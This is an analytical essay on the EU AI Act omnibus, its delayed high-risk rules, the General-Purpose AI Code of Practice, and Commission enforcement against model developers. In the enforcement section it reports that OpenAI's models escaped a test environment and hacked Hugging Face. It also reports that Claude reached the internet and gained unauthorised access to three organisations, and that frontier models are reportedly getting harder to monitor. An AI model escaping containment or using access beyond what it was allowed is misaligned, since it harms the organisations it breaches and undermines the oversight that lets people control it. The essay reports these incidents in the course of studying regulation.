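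### The digital-rights objection

Digital-rights groups opposed both the delay of the high-risk rules and any reopening of the Act. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations including Access Now and Amnesty International warned that implementation was becoming "a de facto second legislative arena". They described a pattern in which companies first present safeguards as burdens, then call for targeted simplification, and finally press for delays, exceptions and weaker oversight. They argued that problems with standards and guidance called for more support and better-resourced authorities.

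Lobbying over the model rules partly supports this warning. The Commission proposed no delay to these rules, but eco and Meta used the negotiations to ask for one, and Meta had earlier called for the deletion of Chapter V. The EU refused both requests. Reopening the law exposed the model rules to pressure, though their dates did not change, so even safety groups that care only about models have a reason to oppose reopening it.

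The groups also object that high-risk systems already affect people. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* lists workplaces, public services, health, education, policing, migration and justice among the areas where organisations already use AI. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, gave the example of a person who is refused a loan because of a biased model and never learns why. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), calls the delay to the high-risk rules the most consequential change in the omnibus.

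These groups give examples of harm but do not estimate how much harm the delay will cause. Data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination laws still apply during the delay, so a rejected applicant has some protection. But these laws often help only after a person suspects that something went wrong. The high-risk rules require the provider to check for bias and document the system before selling it, which matters most when the person affected does not know that AI was used.

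Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, said the proposal would benefit Big Tech "almost" exclusively. But manufacturers and their federations pressed hardest for the high-risk delay, and Meta failed to get the pause it wanted on the rules for models.

### Does readiness concede the case for delay?

Caroli and Uuk used the finished Code to rebut the claim that model developers had no means of complying, without conceding that the high-risk rules could wait. Their rebuttal does not imply that companies without such a tool should get more time, and the argument that duties come from the Act itself counts against an extension.

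The defence shares the Commission's reasoning only when it rests on readiness as the reason for treating the two sets of rules differently. This implies that a legal duty should wait until companies have a recognised way to fulfil it, which was the Commission's case for the omnibus. In July 2025, Politico reported that the Commission might postpone the implementation of the Code to the end of the year. If the text itself had been delayed that long, the same reasoning would have supported postponing the model rules too.

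It also gives the people who write the tools some control over when the law starts. EDRi and the other signatories of the July 2025 letter blamed industry for most of the delay to the standards, a delay that companies then cited as a reason to stop the clock. DIGITALEUROPE's explanation, that the work was new and difficult, may account for much of the delay. But companies that benefit from a later deadline have little reason to hurry. The Code had a similar problem. Caroli and Uuk thought its drafters had already weakened it substantially after two months of trying to accommodate industry's concerns.

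The number and resources of the companies give a firmer basis for the distinction. A few large developers can work out how to comply with broad duties, while many smaller firms need detailed guidance. This justifies extra help for the smaller firms, but not necessarily a delay. Common specifications, the fallback that CeSIA pointed to, could provide some of that help. DIGITALEUROPE used the absence of standards to justify more time, but it also asked the EU to delete the Commission's power to issue common specifications, arguing that this power undermines investment in standards.

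Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules too demanding, also doubts that the delay solved much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. The high-risk dates are now fixed, but if important standards are still missing as December 2027 approaches, companies will be able to repeat the argument that won them this delay and ask for another.

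## How the model rules can weaken without being amended

The EU kept the model rules on schedule and did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those duties can still weaken if the Code requires less of developers than the Act does, if the Commission does not use its powers, or if it cannot check what companies tell it. By December 2026 there was some evidence of each problem, although the final Code had partly corrected the first.

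### Fundamental rights in the Code

In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the Code. The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency, along with five sitting and two former MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that "assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy" had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

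The draft required developers of models with systemic risk to assess one group of risks, but let them choose whether to consider a second group, which included risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators said the drafters had confused the question of which models face the strictest duties with the question of which risks their developers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether those duties apply. Once they apply, the negotiators argued, the developer must assess every kind of systemic risk, including harm that does not depend on unusual capabilities. For example, a widely used model could discriminate against some of its users, or its owner could steer it towards extreme political positions.

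They also argued on constitutional grounds that a voluntary code could not narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed, because under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice only the legislature can adopt the essential rules of a law. They asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that narrowed it.

The Act's wording partly supports the drafters. Its definition limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, a phrase the negotiators did not discuss. But the same definition names fundamental rights, so it is hard to justify leaving that whole category of risk to developers' choice.

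The final Code of July 2025 was a compromise. Its safety chapter commits signatories to list possible systemic risks for each model, including by considering risks to fundamental rights and to society, and then to decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Signatories must assess only four risks regardless of that decision: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Considering fundamental rights is therefore no longer optional, but whether a developer fully assesses risks to them still depends largely on its own judgement.

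The compromise gave the strongest protection against the dangers that AI safety groups stress most, and weaker protection against those that concern digital-rights groups. Viktoria Henkemeier and Samuel Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, criticised the Code for not classifying gender-based discrimination and violence as systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter. A developer could still identify them as systemic risks, but the Code does not require it to.

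The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers part of the gap, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees the DSA as the main framework for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. However, the DSA does not regulate how companies build or train models, and its duties to assess systemic risks apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

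The Code's effect also depends on how the AI Office interprets it. In July 2026, the office met signatories to discuss "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had begun to do so. If these clauses were read loosely, one reckless company could lower the standard for all of them. The AI Office said that developers could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). This is a strict reading, but the office could later adopt a looser one without amending the Code.

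### A year of duties without fines

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, model developers had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. Training-data summaries give some idea of how well developers complied during that year, because Article 53 requires developers to publish them and anyone can check whether they exist.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only cursory information or none. In late August 2026, when the Commission first used its new powers, it asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

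This shows that informal contact had not been enough to get answers from some of the 30 companies, even about one of the easier duties. The companies had not necessarily broken the law, since developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The powers that began in August 2026

Eliška Andrš of FLI described the Commission's powers in an overview published before they took effect. The Commission can request documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal or recall, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with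 a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company offering a GPAI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request. Euractiv adds that if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another before imposing such a fine.

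Andrš also pointed out that others can prompt the Commission to act. National market surveillance authorities can ask it to enforce the rules, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. These routes make it harder for the Commission to overlook a problem, but none of them allows another body to punish a model developer if the Commission decides not to.

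### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first major test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

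Drawing on Euronews coverage, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal information requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the office had "started enforcing these rules", without naming the companies. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

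On 4 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. The story, which ran as Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), cited Bloomberg, whose sources said formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 6 December, the Commission was more cautious, with a spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The table shows how far the Commission had gone.

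| Power | What it allows | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself | No |
| Required measures | Order compliance or a reduction in risk | No |
| Market measures | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |

Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and asking for evidence before opening a case is normal procedure. The record so far shows neither that the Commission is reluctant to enforce the model rules nor that it will use its stronger powers.

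The Act may also not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) likewise raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

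Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models escaped. If a company had already placed a model on the EU market, the wording of the exemption would not cover its later tests of that model. An incident with an unreleased model could still be useful evidence if it exposed weak security or monitoring that the company also relied on for its released models. If the lawyers are right, though, the Commission could not close the gap through stricter enforcement, because the gap would come from the law as adopted in 2024 rather than from the omnibus or weak enforcement.

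### Checking what companies declare

Even a determined regulator needs reliable evidence. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this need in an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of the member states' heads of state or government. Stuart Russell and other researchers joined them, as did two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper.

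According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

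The complaint about declarations is well founded. A developer calculates its own training compute, and an outsider who can only use the finished model cannot directly check the figure. The developer also runs most of the safety tests. Even if it reports every result truthfully, the results can be misleading if the tests were too easy or its staff did not try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

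Information requests do not solve this problem, because the answers come from the same company. The threat of a fine for a false answer helps only if someone can detect that the answer is false. To do that, the AI Office would have to repeat some of the tests itself, inspect training records or send in independent evaluators. It has done some preparatory work on using independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. In April, FLI addressed the same weakness by requesting deep access to models and strict rules on conflicts of interest.

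The letter states that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, which goes further than the public evidence. On 25 November, the Commission said it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether the incidents had affected the EU. The claim may be correct, but the Commission's need to ask illustrates the letter's broader point that the regulator depends on the companies for basic facts.

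Their third request depends on other governments. According to Uuk, the EU had already backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries also supported. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies. An international body might eventually help with verification, but the AI Office needs its own capacity in the meantime.

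### Staff and speed

The AI Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit in September 2026, according to a *New York Times* article that Uuk summarised. The signatories of the June 2025 letter had asked for 100. The newspaper said that shortages of staff and money were hampering enforcement and that the office was still building the technical expertise it needed.

The unit's size does not show how many people it needs, and the scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, adds expertise. But the AI Office's work has also grown. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) notes that the omnibus centralised oversight of AI systems built on GPAI models under the office. Unless its staff grows too, the office may have less time for the models themselves.

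Axel Voss, who had signed the negotiators' letter in 2025, criticised the Commission again after the hacking incidents. He said its working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

The Commission maintained publicly that the law is strong and is being applied. Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports the EU's view that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. This answer concerns legal powers, but the critics mainly questioned whether the Commission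 has the people and the speed to use them.

### FLI's feedback on cases about AI systems

FLI's feedback of 19 November 2026 concerns a different subject, the draft procedures under Articles 75c and 75d of the amended Act for cases in which the AI Office enforces the rules on AI systems. The procedures for cases against model developers are in a separate regulation, which had to be in place before the Commission's powers began in August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). FLI commented on the draft of that regulation in April.

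In the November feedback, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the draft's limitation periods, which set how long the Commission has to act on an infringement. It also supported the safeguards on access to the case file, the evidence that a company under investigation may inspect to defend itself. The file can contain information from employees, customers or competitors, who may stay silent if they fear exposure. This helps explain why FLI wanted stronger protection for these sources.

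The feedback is still relevant to the model rules because a company that makes both a model and the chatbot built on it answers to the AI Office for both. A source who knows about problems with the chatbot may therefore also know about problems with the model. But none of FLI's November recommendations would change what Articles 53 and 55 require.

### Could the digital fitness check reopen the model rules?

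The Commission presented the omnibus and the other proposals of November 2025 as the first step in simplifying EU digital law. The second is the digital fitness check, a review of the cumulative effect of existing digital legislation. According to Niestadt, the check's public consultation was open until 11 March 2026.

The fitness check cannot change the model rules by itself. Amending Article 53 or 55 would take a new Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and no such proposal was known by early December 2026. But the AI Act is part of the EU's digital rulebook, and the omnibus also followed consultations on how the law was working. The fitness check could give companies such as Meta another chance to argue for weaker model rules. In an article summarised in the Future of Life Institute newsletter, Amnesty International warned that the check could support further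 deregulation.

After the summer's incidents, reopening the Act could also make it stricter. Voss complained that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI, and other members of Parliament proposed adding liability provisions to the Act. The *New York Times* reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

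The Commission can change the training-compute threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) lets it do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the Act would no longer presume that models between the two figures pose systemic risk. Their developers would not have to meet the Article 55 duties unless the Commission designated the models individually, even though the text of Article 55 would be unchanged.
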